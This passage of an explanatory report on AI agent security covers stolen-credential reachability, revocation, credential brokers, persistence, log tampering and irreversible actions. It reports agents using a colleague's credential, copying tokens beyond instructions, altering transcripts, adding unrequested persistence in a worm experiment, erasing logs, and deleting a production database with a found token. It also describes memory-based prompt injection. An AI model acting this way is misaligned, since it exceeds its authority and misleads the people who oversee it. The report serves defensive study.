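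In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real programming sessions using a second AI model, which played the user and invented the results of the agent's commands. In each continuation, the user asks the agent to upload its changes to a code-hosting service. The service rejects the agent's own credential, but a nearby file contains a colleague's valid one. If the agent used it, the record would name the colleague. The agent misused the colleague's credential in one to six of the 100 runs, depending on the agent's model.

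The differences between the three models could be partly due to chance because there were so few cases. The rate is low, but the obstacle is common, and an operator whose agents run into it every day would probably see some misuse. The upload would look like the colleague's work to the code-hosting service. Lim and Neo also cite an OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job running.

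Security teams can look for other clues, such as activity at three in the morning or a sudden burst of requests, but agents make these less informative. On the Harvard cluster, agents worked through nights and weekends and issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people. A team used to seeing this from legitimate accounts will have a harder time noticing a thief who behaves the same way.

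### Counting what one token reaches

It is possible to work out in advance how far a stolen credential could lead. Draw every machine and account as a node, and draw an arrow from one node to another whenever a credential found on the first opens the second. Then start with the set of nodes the agent controls and add every node that an arrow leads to from inside the set. Repeat until nothing new appears. In symbols, if Rₜ is the set after t steps, then

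Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ ∪ {v : some node in Rₜ holds a credential for v}.

The set never shrinks and the number of nodes is finite, so the process always ends. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) uses a similar graph of users and hosts and defines reachability as the fraction of hosts that an intruder can get to from the ones already compromised.

Suppose an agent works in a container that holds a token for the company's code repository and the password to a test database. The token allows changes to the repository, including the instructions that the build server follows, so it effectively gives control of the build server. The build server stores one key for publishing packages to a registry and another for the company's cloud account. The cloud account gives access to the production cluster, the customer database and the backups. The cluster also stores a copy of the customer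 database's password.

The agent can reach all eight systems outside the container in four steps, seven of them through the repository token. It reaches the repository and the test database first, then the build server, then the package registry and the cloud account, and finally the cluster, the customer database and the backups.

| Change to the example | Systems reached, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
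| The cloud account no longer opens the customer database directly | 8 |
| The build server no longer holds the cloud key | 4 |
| The repository token can read but not change the code | 2 |
| The cloud key expires after 5 minutes, and the agent needs 10 to find and use it | 4 |
| The cloud key expires after 5 minutes, and the agent needs 2 | 8 |

Removing the direct path to the customer database achieves nothing here, because the agent can still get the password from the cluster. Making the repository token read-only cuts off six systems, even though the cloud account is unchanged. The last two rows assume that the build server receives a new cloud key for each build. A short key lifetime helps only if it is shorter than the time the agent needs. Even the slower agent might eventually succeed if it stays on the build server and prepares everything before the next key arrives.

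Real graphs also change from hour to hour, so one drawn at a quiet time may miss the most important arrow. When an administrator logs in to repair a machine, their credentials generally stay in its memory or cache until logout or a restart. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* calls this credential residue and describes it as the main source of the powerful network credentials that intruders find. *D2M* (2020) models an attacker who collects leftover credentials from machine after machine until one credential gives control of the whole network.

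Reachability also weights every system equally, so losing the test database counts as much as losing the backups. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 for the damage its loss would do, and gives each agent a limited budget of damage. It proves that if every agent passes on no more than part of its own permissions and remaining budget, a compromised sub-agent can never reach anything its parent couldn't. The proof is simple and useful, but it covers only the authority that agents hand to one another, not an administrator's key that a sub-agent finds in a log. The guarantee also does little when an agent passes on everything it has, as the agents that Li and colleagues tested did, because the sub-agent can then reach everything its parent can.

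### Revocation, and what outlives it

Revoking a key makes the service refuse every copy of it, while deleting the key from a file removes only that copy. Rotation means issuing a new credential, moving the legitimate programs over to it, and revoking the old one.

Owners are often slow to deal with exposed credentials. Demir and colleagues searched about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys, which had been exposed for an average of 12 months. After they notified the owners, about half of the exposed credentials were gone from the sites within two weeks. But anyone who had already copied a key could still use it unless the owner had also revoked it.

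A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or until the service starts refusing it, whichever comes first. Let L be the token's remaining life at the moment of theft, D the time until somebody notices and orders revocation, and P the time until the order takes effect everywhere. The thief then has

min(L, D + P).

For a static key, L is effectively unlimited, and D is usually much larger than P. Faster revocation does little for an operator who takes a week to notice the theft. A token that expires in an hour limits the damage even if nobody notices.

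An agent can run many commands in an hour, however. At the median rates from the Harvard cluster, a person issues two or three commands in 15 minutes and an agent issues about 53. These rates come from ordinary research work, and an agent could presumably go faster. Security teams that chose their token lifetimes for human intruders should probably reconsider them.

Rotation can also fail if the agent still controls the machine where the operator stores the new credentials. An agent that controls the build server, for example, can take a new cloud key as soon as it is stored there. The operator has to regain control of the machine before rotating the key, or at least do both at once. Shutting down the agent without changing the credentials can fail too, because any process that survives can still use them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment with self-spreading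 agents on an isolated network in which researchers missed one process when they stopped the rest. That process used the administrator credentials it still held to start a second wave.

The hardest part is finding what the thief created while the token worked. In the example, the operator could revoke both of the container's credentials and both of the build server's keys, and change the customer database's password, which the agent could have copied from the cluster. If the agent had created no keys or accounts of its own, it could then no longer reach any of the eight systems. But if it had spent one of its minutes in the cloud account creating a new access key, that key would still work and would not be on anyone's list of stolen credentials. The agent could use it to reach four of the systems: the cloud account, the cluster, the customer database and the backups. OpenAI's agents did something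 similar when they created administrator accounts in the company's package store.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which a central service issues every token, records which token each new one came from, and cancels all the descendants when it revokes the original. This covers only tokens that the service issued, not an account that the thief created directly with the cloud provider, so it is safer to give agents roles that can't create accounts or keys. Revocation also can't recall data that the thief has already copied.

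### The case for controlling the credential

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) argue from their experience at ServiceNow, a maker of business software, that operators should worry less about which commands an agent runs and more about what its credentials allow. The paper is mainly about capability and cost. It compares agents that use a terminal with agents that use a browser or a fixed set of tools, on 729 office tasks such as creating records and ordering equipment.

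Bechard and colleagues found that 97.3% of one model's tool calls on the ServiceNow tasks used curl, a program that sends requests to web services. A gate that allows or forbids programs by name is nearly useless here. If it allows curl, the agent can send any request the service accepts, and if it forbids curl, the agent can write a short script that does the same thing. The service, however, can refuse to delete a record when the credential permits only reading, whatever program sent the request. They therefore recommend accounts limited to a particular role, read-only credentials for agents that only look things up, and records kept by the service itself. Zheng and colleagues agree that filtering commands is insufficient, because an agent can achieve the same effect through a script.

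Replacing an agent's terminal with a few narrow tools does not always stop it from running code. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, Bechard and colleagues found that an agent with a fixed set of tools reached data that none of those tools exposed, by creating a script and running it on the server. They accept that narrow tools are easier to control and audit, but here the restriction led the agent to do the same thing in a way that was harder to audit.

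They also recommend a local proxy, a separate program that holds the credential and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. *Caging the Agents* describes the same arrangement. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy, subject to its limits on destination and rate, so the arrow from the agent's container to the service remains in the graph. But the attacker never obtains the credential and so cannot use it from anywhere else.

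Another experiment by Bechard and colleagues suggests that agents can be useful without seeing the credentials they use. They gave an agent a single tool that sent any request to the service and added the credential automatically. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this agent completed 73.5% of the tasks, compared with 72.7% for the terminal agent, which could read its credentials from environment variables. The experiment was about tool design, and the single-tool agent had no shell, so it isn't a direct test of a proxy. The researchers ran no attacks, and they acknowledge that their terminal agent lacks the protections they recommend.

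### What a broker adds

A broker goes further than a simple proxy by deciding whether to allow each request and issuing a credential for that request alone. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) presents one built for changes to cloud systems. The agent holds no credential that can change anything. To open port 443 of a firewall to the company's internal network, for example, the agent submits a proposal. A separate approval system checks the proposal against the company's policy and signs a certificate that states exactly what change is allowed.

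The agent then presents the certificate to the broker, which checks the signature and expiry date and compares the request with the approved change. The broker also confirms that nobody has used the certificate before, that the company's policy hasn't changed since, and that the firewall is still in the state the approval was based on. If every check succeeds, the broker obtains a temporary credential for that one operation, makes the change and signs a record of the result. Amazon's cloud service can't always limit a credential to a particular port, so a proxy inspects that part of the request.

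To revoke approvals, the operator raises a shared counter, and the broker rejects every certificate issued under an earlier number. The broker checks the counter every five seconds, and revocation took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. Revocation stops the broker from issuing new credentials, but existing credentials keep working until they expire. The broker's Kubernetes credentials last 60 seconds. Its Amazon credentials last 15 minutes, the shortest period Amazon allows, and He and Yu rely on the credentials' narrow scope to limit what a thief could do in that time.

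The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds to a change in Amazon's cloud, which hardly matters for an agent that edits firewall rules. It also rejected every invalid request in nine kinds of test, each with 1,000 cases. The broker was built to catch these violations, so the result shows that its checks work as designed but doesn't rule out other ways in for attackers.

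He and Yu's security proof assumes that agents hold no other credentials that could change production systems, and that those systems accept changes only from the broker. A forgotten key in a startup file violates the first assumption. The audit in *Caging the Agents* found keys in such files, so an operator who installs a broker still has to find and remove the old credentials. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of existing defences, still lists brokered credentials as an open research problem.

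Another approach, described in *AI Identity* (2026), is to tie each token to a cryptographic key that stays with the legitimate agent. Each request needs a fresh signature from that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. If the credentials in the Hugging Face case had worked this way, posting them to a message board would have achieved little. An intruder who controls the agent itself, however, can have it sign the requests.

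### Harm with a valid credential

These measures limit which systems an agent can reach, but it can still do damage on the systems it is meant to use. *AI Identity* notes that OAuth confirms that a token is valid and covers the requested operation, but can't prevent an attacker's text from causing a properly authenticated agent to use its privileges on the wrong target. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem again, and it remains even when credentials are better protected.

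*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) examines a system that keeps credentials in a vault outside the agent's environment, and scores each threat by likelihood and impact before and after this protection. The score for an agent discovering a credential falls from 20 to 4, while the score for a connection that has more permissions than it needs falls only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the contrast makes sense because hiding a key doesn't limit what the agent can ask the vault to do with it.

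Narrower permissions help, up to a point. An agent that removes old backups needs permission to delete backups, and the same permission lets it delete the wrong ones. As He and Yu acknowledge, their broker can't judge whether an approved change is safe. If the approval system accepts a harmful proposal, the broker will carry it out.

Many harmful commands don't involve a separate credential. During the study, agents on the Harvard cluster deleted files 23,655 times with a command that skips confirmation. Most of these deletions were presumably routine cleanup. But in 3.5% of the uses of a related command, which deletes a folder and everything in it, the variable that should have named the folder was empty, so the command targeted a much larger part of the file system than intended. The agents ran under their users' own accounts, so a broker guarding the users' cloud keys would have had no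 part in deciding whether these commands ran.

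## How do persistence and log tampering prevent a full cleanup?

Replacing stolen credentials keeps an intruder from logging in again, but it doesn't undo the intruder's changes. To restore the machine to its earlier state, the operator has to find every change, usually by checking the logs. If an agent plants code to run next month and also edits the logs, the operator has no obvious way to tell when the search is complete.

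### A stored change and a later trigger

To persist, an agent leaves a change in storage, such as a line in a file or a scheduled task, and a later event triggers it. Nothing needs to run in between, so an investigator who lists the machine's processes may see nothing wrong.

| Stored change | What sets it off | Where an investigator can look |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | The clock | The schedules of every user, including the system's own |
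| Service | The machine starts, or the service's process stops | The list of services, compared with an older list |
| Startup file | Somebody logs in or opens a terminal | The file, compared with a saved copy |
| New account or login key | An outsider logs in | Account lists, accepted keys and login records |
| Repository hook or editor task | A developer works on the project | Project files that other programs run |
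| Agent memory | A request on the same subject | The stored notes and, if known, their sources |
| Agent settings | The next session starts | The settings files, compared with a saved copy |
| Installed skill | The agent chooses it for a task | The skill's instructions and scripts |

Administrators have dealt with scheduled tasks, services and startup files for decades, but an agent's memory and skills are newer places for an attack to persist. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examines how the old and new places combine in assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs all the time on its owner's computer, reads messages from many sources and keeps notes between sessions. The paper defines a sleeper channel as an attack in which an outsider's text enters by one route, stays in storage, and later takes effect by another route without the outsider's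 further involvement. The owner may trigger it with an innocent request, the agent may trigger it during its own work, or an outside event such as a timer may trigger it without the agent.

In their main example, a stranger sends the assistant an email with a tip about a daily health check and a web address. The assistant summarizes the email in a note. Days later, the owner asks for "that daily health-check we got the email about", and the assistant finds the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the stranger's address. The scheduler accepts jobs only from the owner, but that doesn't stop this delayed form of Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the owner did ask for the job.

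The operator now has to remove both the job and the note, because the job keeps running without the note, and the assistant can use the note to create the job again the next time the owner asks. A scanner for malicious programs has nothing to match in the note, which is only a sentence or two of ordinary English.

The paper presents a position and a design, with little evidence so far. Maloyan and Namiot traced the route through OpenClaw's source code. In a small probe, a model that had received OpenClaw's warning about untrusted content still requested the stranger's job in 19 of 20 trials. They supplied the note and the request directly instead of running the whole product, and they have planned the full measurement but not published it. These results are enough to take the route seriously, but they don't show how often anyone uses it.

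Their defence labels every stored item with its sources, and an item made from others inherits all of their sources. The scheduled job would carry two labels, one for the owner and one for the stranger's email. A check outside the model lets the job through only if every source is trusted or the owner has given that exact job a one-time approval on a separate device. They prove that the rule holds under seven assumptions, one of which is that the labelling covers every read and write. But their prototype so far covers five of the ten points where labelling or checking has to happen.

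Such labels would also help with cleanup, since an operator could search for everything derived from the stranger's email and find both the note and the job. But they would probably lead to many approval requests. Everything the model has read since the session began counts as a source, so after one untrusted email, every later action with lasting effects needs the owner's approval.

### Files that wait for another program

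A coding agent can leave behind code that runs later without touching the system's schedules or services. Commey (2026) points out in *Names Are Not Objects* that editors run tasks when a developer opens a folder, agent programs run hooks defined in a project's settings, and the version-control tool git follows the configuration of any directory it accepts as a repository. These programs run outside the agent's sandbox with the developer's full permissions, so a sandbox can confine every command the agent runs and still let it write a file that one of them later executes.

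Commey tested eight attacks of this kind against a list of permitted tools combined with a sandbox modelled on those in current products, and all eight succeeded. For some attacks, Commey then acted as the developer, using the repository or starting the planted program without a sandbox. Editor tasks and agent hooks need an interactive editor, so for those attacks Commey checked only that the file the editor would read contained the harmful instructions. Those results are a little weaker because the instructions never ran.

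Commey's system resolves each file name to the actual file and asks a reviewer before the agent writes a file that other tools execute. It blocked three of the eight attacks and held five for review. Because Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, this shows that the gap exists and that a system can close it, but not how well the defence would work against other people's attacks. The gap also appears in real incidents. Commey reproduced ten that had been publicly disclosed, and six worked despite the ordinary sandbox, because the harmful part was a file in the project or a write through a link.

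Investigators can easily miss such files. Git and some editors recognise a special directory by the files in it, so a search for the usual directory names will not find them all. Copying the project to a clean machine doesn't reliably remove the files. A copy from the code-hosting service leaves out hooks stored in git's private folder, but it includes editor tasks and build instructions that the agent saved as part of the project.

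### Persistence that nobody asked for

In all of these examples, an attacker wants the change to survive. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which describes the experiment where one missed process restarted the spread, also reports two cases where the agents added persistence on their own.

The researchers built a closed network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one deliberate weakness and none with defensive software. An agent running on a freely available model, small enough for a single graphics processor, had to find machines, take them over and start a copy of itself on each. In 15 seven-day runs, it placed copies on an average of 20.4 machines per run. The procedure ended when a copy was running, and neither the prompts nor the success measures required the copy to survive a restart or an attempt to stop it.

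In one case, the agent registered its copy as a service so the machine would restart it if it stopped. In another, it created a scheduled task that relaunched the copy at intervals, and the copy came back after its process was killed. The researchers removed both.

They think the agent inferred from its general goal of keeping a working copy that these measures would make the copy more robust. That seems right, and the agent need not have wanted to survive. Competent administrators also set up important programs to restart after a failure, and the model had presumably read many instructions for doing so. The agent's tools also already included one that installs a listener for continued access to a machine.

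Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the researchers, who were measuring how the worm spread and not searching for persistence, report them as anecdotes. But an agent with a legitimate long-running job could reason in the same way. If an operator tells it to keep a data import running, creating a new service or scheduled task is a natural way to comply, and that service or task will remain after the operator has closed the session and forgotten about it.

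### Why stopping the agent is not removal

Killing a process stops its code, and ending a session closes the conversation with the model. Neither deletes files, scheduled jobs, accounts or notes in the agent's memory, and a process the agent started may keep running after the session ends.

Suppose an agent has had administrator rights on a company's build server for twenty minutes. It has added a scheduled task to the server, created a new key in the company's cloud account, and put a line into the build instructions in the code repository. That line restores the scheduled task whenever a build runs.

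| What the operator does | What remains |
|---|---|
| Kills the agent's process | The task, the cloud key and the line |
| Also deletes the scheduled task | The cloud key and the line, and the task returns with the next build |
| Rebuilds the server instead | The cloud key and the line, and the task returns with the next build |
| Removes the line, revokes the key, then rebuilds the server | Nothing on this list |

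Even a complete rebuild fails here if the operator does it too early. The same can happen across a network. In the worm experiment, copies on other machines could attack a repaired machine again, so the operator has to isolate the machines before repairing them. Repairing them one at a time while the rest stay connected may achieve very little.

Removing changes one by one is reasonable when the agent ran as an ordinary user and a log it couldn't alter lists everything it wrote. But an agent that has had administrator rights could have replaced the programs that list files, tasks and processes, so an investigator can't trust them to show every change. Because the agent could control anything inside a virtual machine, the worm's designers put the controls that contained it in the system underneath. For the same reason, an investigator has to examine the disk from another machine or give up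 on repairing the installation.

An operator can avoid searching for everything the agent changed on a machine by erasing the machine and reinstalling it from an image, a complete saved copy of a system. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) used the same principle in their experiments. They set up each agent in a virtual machine, saved a clean snapshot, and restored it before every attack so that nothing left over from one test could affect the next.

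Their snapshots were trustworthy because they predated the attacks and the agents couldn't change them. An operator has to verify both conditions. If the agent got in three weeks before anyone noticed, last week's image contains its changes. The agents in OpenAI's network replaced a trusted container image with their own, and rebuilding from it would have reinstalled their code. An operator could detect such a swap by comparing the image with a fingerprint of the original, stored where the agent had no write access.

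A rebuilt machine is of little use until the operator restores its files, but those files may include the startup file, the project with its editor task, or the assistant's memory. The operator can restore customer records with some confidence, since programs normally read them without executing them. An agent's memory is riskier to restore because the agent may act on anything it reads there. Discarding the memory is safer, but the agent then loses whatever useful things it had learned.

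### Four ways to spoil a log

A reliable log would shorten this work considerably. But anyone who can write to the log can damage it in several ways, each of which hinders the investigation differently.

Deleting log entries removes the evidence that something happened, but it often leaves a gap, such as a missing sequence number or an hour with no entries on a busy machine, so an investigator may at least know where to look.

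Altering a log entry can do more harm than deleting it. An altered entry leaves no gap, and an investigator who finds a harmless command recorded at the right time and place may declare a machine clean when it still needs work. The OpenAI agents that made a transcript show one command while another ran were altering the record in this way.

Forging a log means adding entries for events that never happened. A false entry can make a colleague's account look responsible or send the investigator to the wrong server. Once the investigator finds one, the genuine entries also become harder to trust, because they look the same as forged ones. Forgery poses another danger with agents, because the products that Li and colleagues tested treated an invented transcript entry as a message from the user.

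Switching logging off can lose more information than deleting logs, because a deleted file may survive in a backup, but nobody can recover a record that was never written. It leaves a gap in the log, which on a little-used machine looks the same as inactivity. Operators can tell the two apart by having each machine send a short message every minute, with an alarm if one is missing.

All four also affect the decision to rebuild. An operator who finds six changes in an intact log may be able to remove them and stop, but if the log is damaged, the operator can't tell whether there was a seventh.

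### Tests of agents' own logs

The coding agents that Li and colleagues studied could rewrite their transcripts. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues ran a comparable test on four always-on, open-source assistants: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a sandbox. The researchers mostly kept the recommended settings. A monitor in the operating system's kernel, outside the agent's control, recorded what each agent did.

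In one test, the agent received a secret, which ended up in its session log, and then a chat message telling it to delete the log's contents. OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw complied, and Nanobot's log survived. In another test, the agent was told to empty its security audit log. OpenClaw and NemoClaw did so, and the test did not apply to IronClaw or Nanobot.

Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked once in up to three tries. That is the right standard for testing whether an agent can write to its log, but it gives little indication of how often the agent would. The agents were also following instructions, so the tests don't measure any tendency to hide things unprompted. When three other models were tested, IronClaw still deleted its log with all three. OpenClaw failed to delete its session log with one of them, but there were too few tries to show that the log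 was protected.

Nanobot did best, which is odd because the researchers judged that it has no specific protection for its logs, while NemoClaw has some. The likely explanation is that they had switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which the project recommends but leaves off by default, and that the sandbox kept the agent away from the log file. A user who leaves the sandbox off might well see a different result.

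Operating systems have long offered protections against log tampering. They can make a file append-only, so that programs can add lines but not change old ones, and reserve the log folder for a separate account. Pirch and colleagues recommend the same protections for agents. But an administrator can lift these restrictions, so they protect against an agent with ordinary permissions but not one that has taken over the machine.

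### A key that changes with every entry

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method for protecting log entries made before an intruder gains full control of the machine that keeps the log. The intruder can't read those entries, or change or destroy them unnoticed, and the method requires little computation. Schneier and Kelsey's earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps.

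The method relies on two standard tools, a hash function and a message authentication code (MAC). The hash function H turns any text into a short value, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from that value. A MAC is a short tag computed from a text and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce the right tag for a different text.

Before logging starts, the machine and a trusted computer elsewhere agree on a secret starting key, A₁. For each entry Dⱼ, the logging machine then does the following:

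1. It computes a chain value from the new entry and the previous chain value, Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ), so each value depends on every entry so far.
2. It computes a tag for the chain value with the current key, Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), and stores the entry, the chain value and the tag.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one.

The full method also encrypts each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ, so an intruder can't read old entries. Three entries are enough to show the rest of the method. Y₀ is a fixed starting value.

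| Entry | What it records | Chain value | Tag | Key left on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opened a settings file | Y₁ = H(Y₀, D₁) | Z₁ = MAC(A₁, Y₁) | A₂ |
| 2 | The agent copied the cloud key | Y₂ = H(Y₁, D₂) | Z₂ = MAC(A₂, Y₂) | A₃ |
| 3 | The agent started a program as administrator | Y₃ = H(Y₂, D₃) | Z₃ = MAC(A₃, Y₃) | A₄ |

Suppose the agent gains complete control just after entry 3, when the machine holds three entries and the key A₄. If the agent changes entry 2 to say that it read a manual, Y₂ and Y₃ both change and need new tags made with A₂ and A₃. The machine has erased those keys, and the agent can't get them from A₄ because that would mean running the hash function backwards. The trusted computer still has A₁, so it can compute A₂ and A₃, check the tags and find the mismatch.

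Deleting only entry 2 fails for the same reason, since entry 3 would then be in second place with a tag made from the wrong key. The agent could instead delete entries 2 and 3, leaving only entry 1, which is genuine and has a correct tag. But a properly finished log ends with a closing entry, and the agent would need A₂ to write one in second place. The trusted computer can therefore detect that the log is unfinished and that entries may be missing, but not what they contained. A power failure could leave a log that looks much the same.

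The agent can still destroy the log entries, and the method only makes their destruction noticeable. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disc or a printer.

### What the chain does not protect

The agent holds A₄, so it can write an entry 4 that records a routine backup, give it a correct tag, derive A₅ and carry on. The trusted computer will accept all of it. The intruder therefore controls what the log contains from the takeover onwards. In a later message, reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey said that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

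If the agent gets control after the machine has written entry 3 but before it has erased A₃, it can rewrite entry 3, which records the takeover. A logger should therefore record each command and change the key before the command starts. Commey's system similarly writes a record of each permitted request before running it, and doesn't run the request if that write fails. It then writes a second record of the outcome, but if that write fails, the request has already taken effect.

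The old keys must also be unrecoverable. A snapshot from before the attack may contain A₁, and an intruder who reads it can recompute every later key and rewrite the whole log. This is another reason operators need to store the snapshots they keep for rebuilding out of the agent's reach.

More basically, the logger must be separate from the agent. If both run as the same user, the agent may be able to read the current key from the start, and then no entry is safe. In Commey's experiments, the records formed a signed chain, but the agent could still cut the log short when Commey removed its sandbox. Commey's system also returns a receipt for each record, so anyone who has kept a receipt for a deleted record can prove that the end of the log is missing.

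### Sending records away at once

Schneier and Kelsey were writing partly about devices such as electronic wallets, which contact a bank only now and then. They say the problem doesn't arise with a fast, reliable and permanent connection, because the machine can send each entry to the trusted computer as it creates it. Production servers usually have such a connection, so for most agents, sending entries immediately is both simpler and stronger than Schneier and Kelsey's scheme.

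| What the intruder does after the takeover | Log with changing keys | Records already sent to a separate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes earlier entries | The entries are lost, but a check reveals it | The separate machine still has them |
| Alters earlier entries | A check reveals it, but the original text is lost | The separate machine still has the original |
| Forges new entries | The check accepts them | The separate machine accepts them |
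| Switches logging off | The log breaks off, which a later check may reveal | The records stop, which an alarm can catch within minutes |

Storing logs on a separate machine doesn't protect them if the agent's credentials also open that machine. A company that keeps its logs in the same cloud account as its servers may lose both if one key is stolen. The receiving machine should accept new records from the server but refuse requests to change or delete old ones.

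Many systems also hold records for a while before sending them. At the median pace of the agents on the Harvard cluster, an agent runs three or four commands during a one-minute delay, and one command is enough to turn off the sender and delete the waiting records. The older method remains useful here because a check would still show that those records were missing. Schneier and Kelsey let the designer adjust the interval between transmissions, with shorter intervals for machines that intruders are likely to take over often. A server that holds credentials worth stealing and where an agent runs commands all day should have a relatively short interval.

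Neither remedy corrects a false record. The worm researchers had their agents send events to a central database as they happened, but didn't rely on it alone, because the program that sent the events was part of the agent's code and copies of the agent could change it. After each run, a separate script logged in to every machine and looked for running copies, open listeners and traces of copies that had stopped. Another check, run from the system underneath the virtual machines, tested whether the agent had administrator access. The researchers counted a machine as taken over only when the database and these checks agreed.

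## What makes an execution irreversible?

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to get past the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using a token it had found on the developer's machine. It had guessed that the volume belonged only to the test environment. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who wrote that a single request removed the database and its backups in nine seconds.

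If someone had deleted the volume from Railway's dashboard, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to cancel. The agent used Railway's API, where deletion took effect immediately. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the API treated the request like one from any script with a valid token. The agent's token covered the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project.

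Early reports treated the loss as permanent. Techzine wrote that the backups were on the deleted volume, the newest remaining restore point was months old, and the disruption lasted hours and required manual reconstruction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the database, then restored it "apparently in full". Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for all its customers, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable, but the post doesn't specify which copy Railway used. Either way, the data still existed while Crane believed it was gone, but only Railway could access it.

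Two weeks earlier, a Railway employee had told another customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The customer's volume had disappeared on 13 April, and they had asked for any copy at all in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. If Railway already held disaster backups for everyone, this customer's data may have been recoverable too.

On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours. The same request that had destroyed a volume in April could now be cancelled. Whether a command is reversible therefore depends on both the command and the deployment, including which copies exist, how long they last and who can restore them.

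### What exact restoration requires

An execution is irreversible for an operator who cannot fully restore its effects with the records and authority it has. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three requirements for exact restoration:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the execution, records the prior state in full.
2. The operator can already write that state back, without another person's help.
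3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The deletion was irreversible for PocketOS even though Railway later restored the data. PocketOS met the first requirement only because Railway had a copy. It failed the second because Crane had to wait for Railway, and the third because rental companies had to work for hours without their recent bookings, and restoring the data could not undo that disruption.

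Waghmare and Sufi sort the actions of agents' tools into five classes. The examples below come from their own draft registry.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Viewing changes that are ready to commit in git | Act |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Making a git commit | Act, then notify |
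| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, credentials and availability belong here | Clearing the list of changes that are ready to commit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or make up for | Running a database command that changes data | Never act without explicit authorisation |

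An action takes the class of its worst effect, and an action the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. An operator can lower an action's class by having a copy saved before each use, unless the action discloses something. R4 is narrower than the definition of irreversible above. For example, the PocketOS deletion belongs in R3 in hindsight because the data was recovered with another company's help, even though PocketOS could not have reversed the deletion alone.

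Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes and argue that how hard an action is to undo depends on the available tools, not on the agent's planning. An agent can't unsend an email, however well it plans. Their proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so it clarifies the problem more than it reveals anything new, but their advice to change the tools is sound. One example is making actions reversible by default, as Railway did.

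### The four harms and the three requirements

Waghmare and Sufi classify tools, not attacks. They did not test their requirements on credential theft, lateral movement, persistence or log tampering, so the classes suggested here for those attacks are judgements.

Credential theft doesn't fit the scheme well. Copying a key leaves the file unchanged, so a classifier that looks only for changes would put the command in R0, even though someone else now has the key. If the operator can revoke the key, the theft of the key itself is compensable. If the key belongs to a colleague or a customer, recovery depends on that person, which makes the theft R3. Any private data that an outsider fetched with the key is R4.

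To reverse lateral movement, the operator needs a record of the prior state of every machine the agent entered and the authority to restore each one. Operators usually have that authority only within their own company. OpenAI could stop its own agents in July, but Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines itself. R3 is therefore the best case for the operator of an agent that gets into another company.

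Persistence is often the easiest of the four to reverse, at least at first. A scheduled task that hasn't run yet is one stored change, and an operator with a copy of the earlier schedule can remove it and meet all three requirements. The task can run without further action from anyone, and once it has, the operator must also undo whatever it did. If it sent data to an outside server, that part is R4.

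Log tampering is restorable if a separate machine already holds the records, but it is R4 if the agent deleted the only copy. The third requirement can also fail if an investigator has already relied on an altered log entry to reconnect a compromised machine.

### How a lost log makes a repairable change irreparable

Log tampering can also make other harms harder to reverse, because the operator has to know what to repair. Suppose an agent changes 40 customers' bank account numbers in a database on Monday, and somebody notices on Friday, before any payments have gone out. Sunday's backup contains the old numbers and the log lists the 40 changed rows, so the operator can correct the database by copying those 40 values back.

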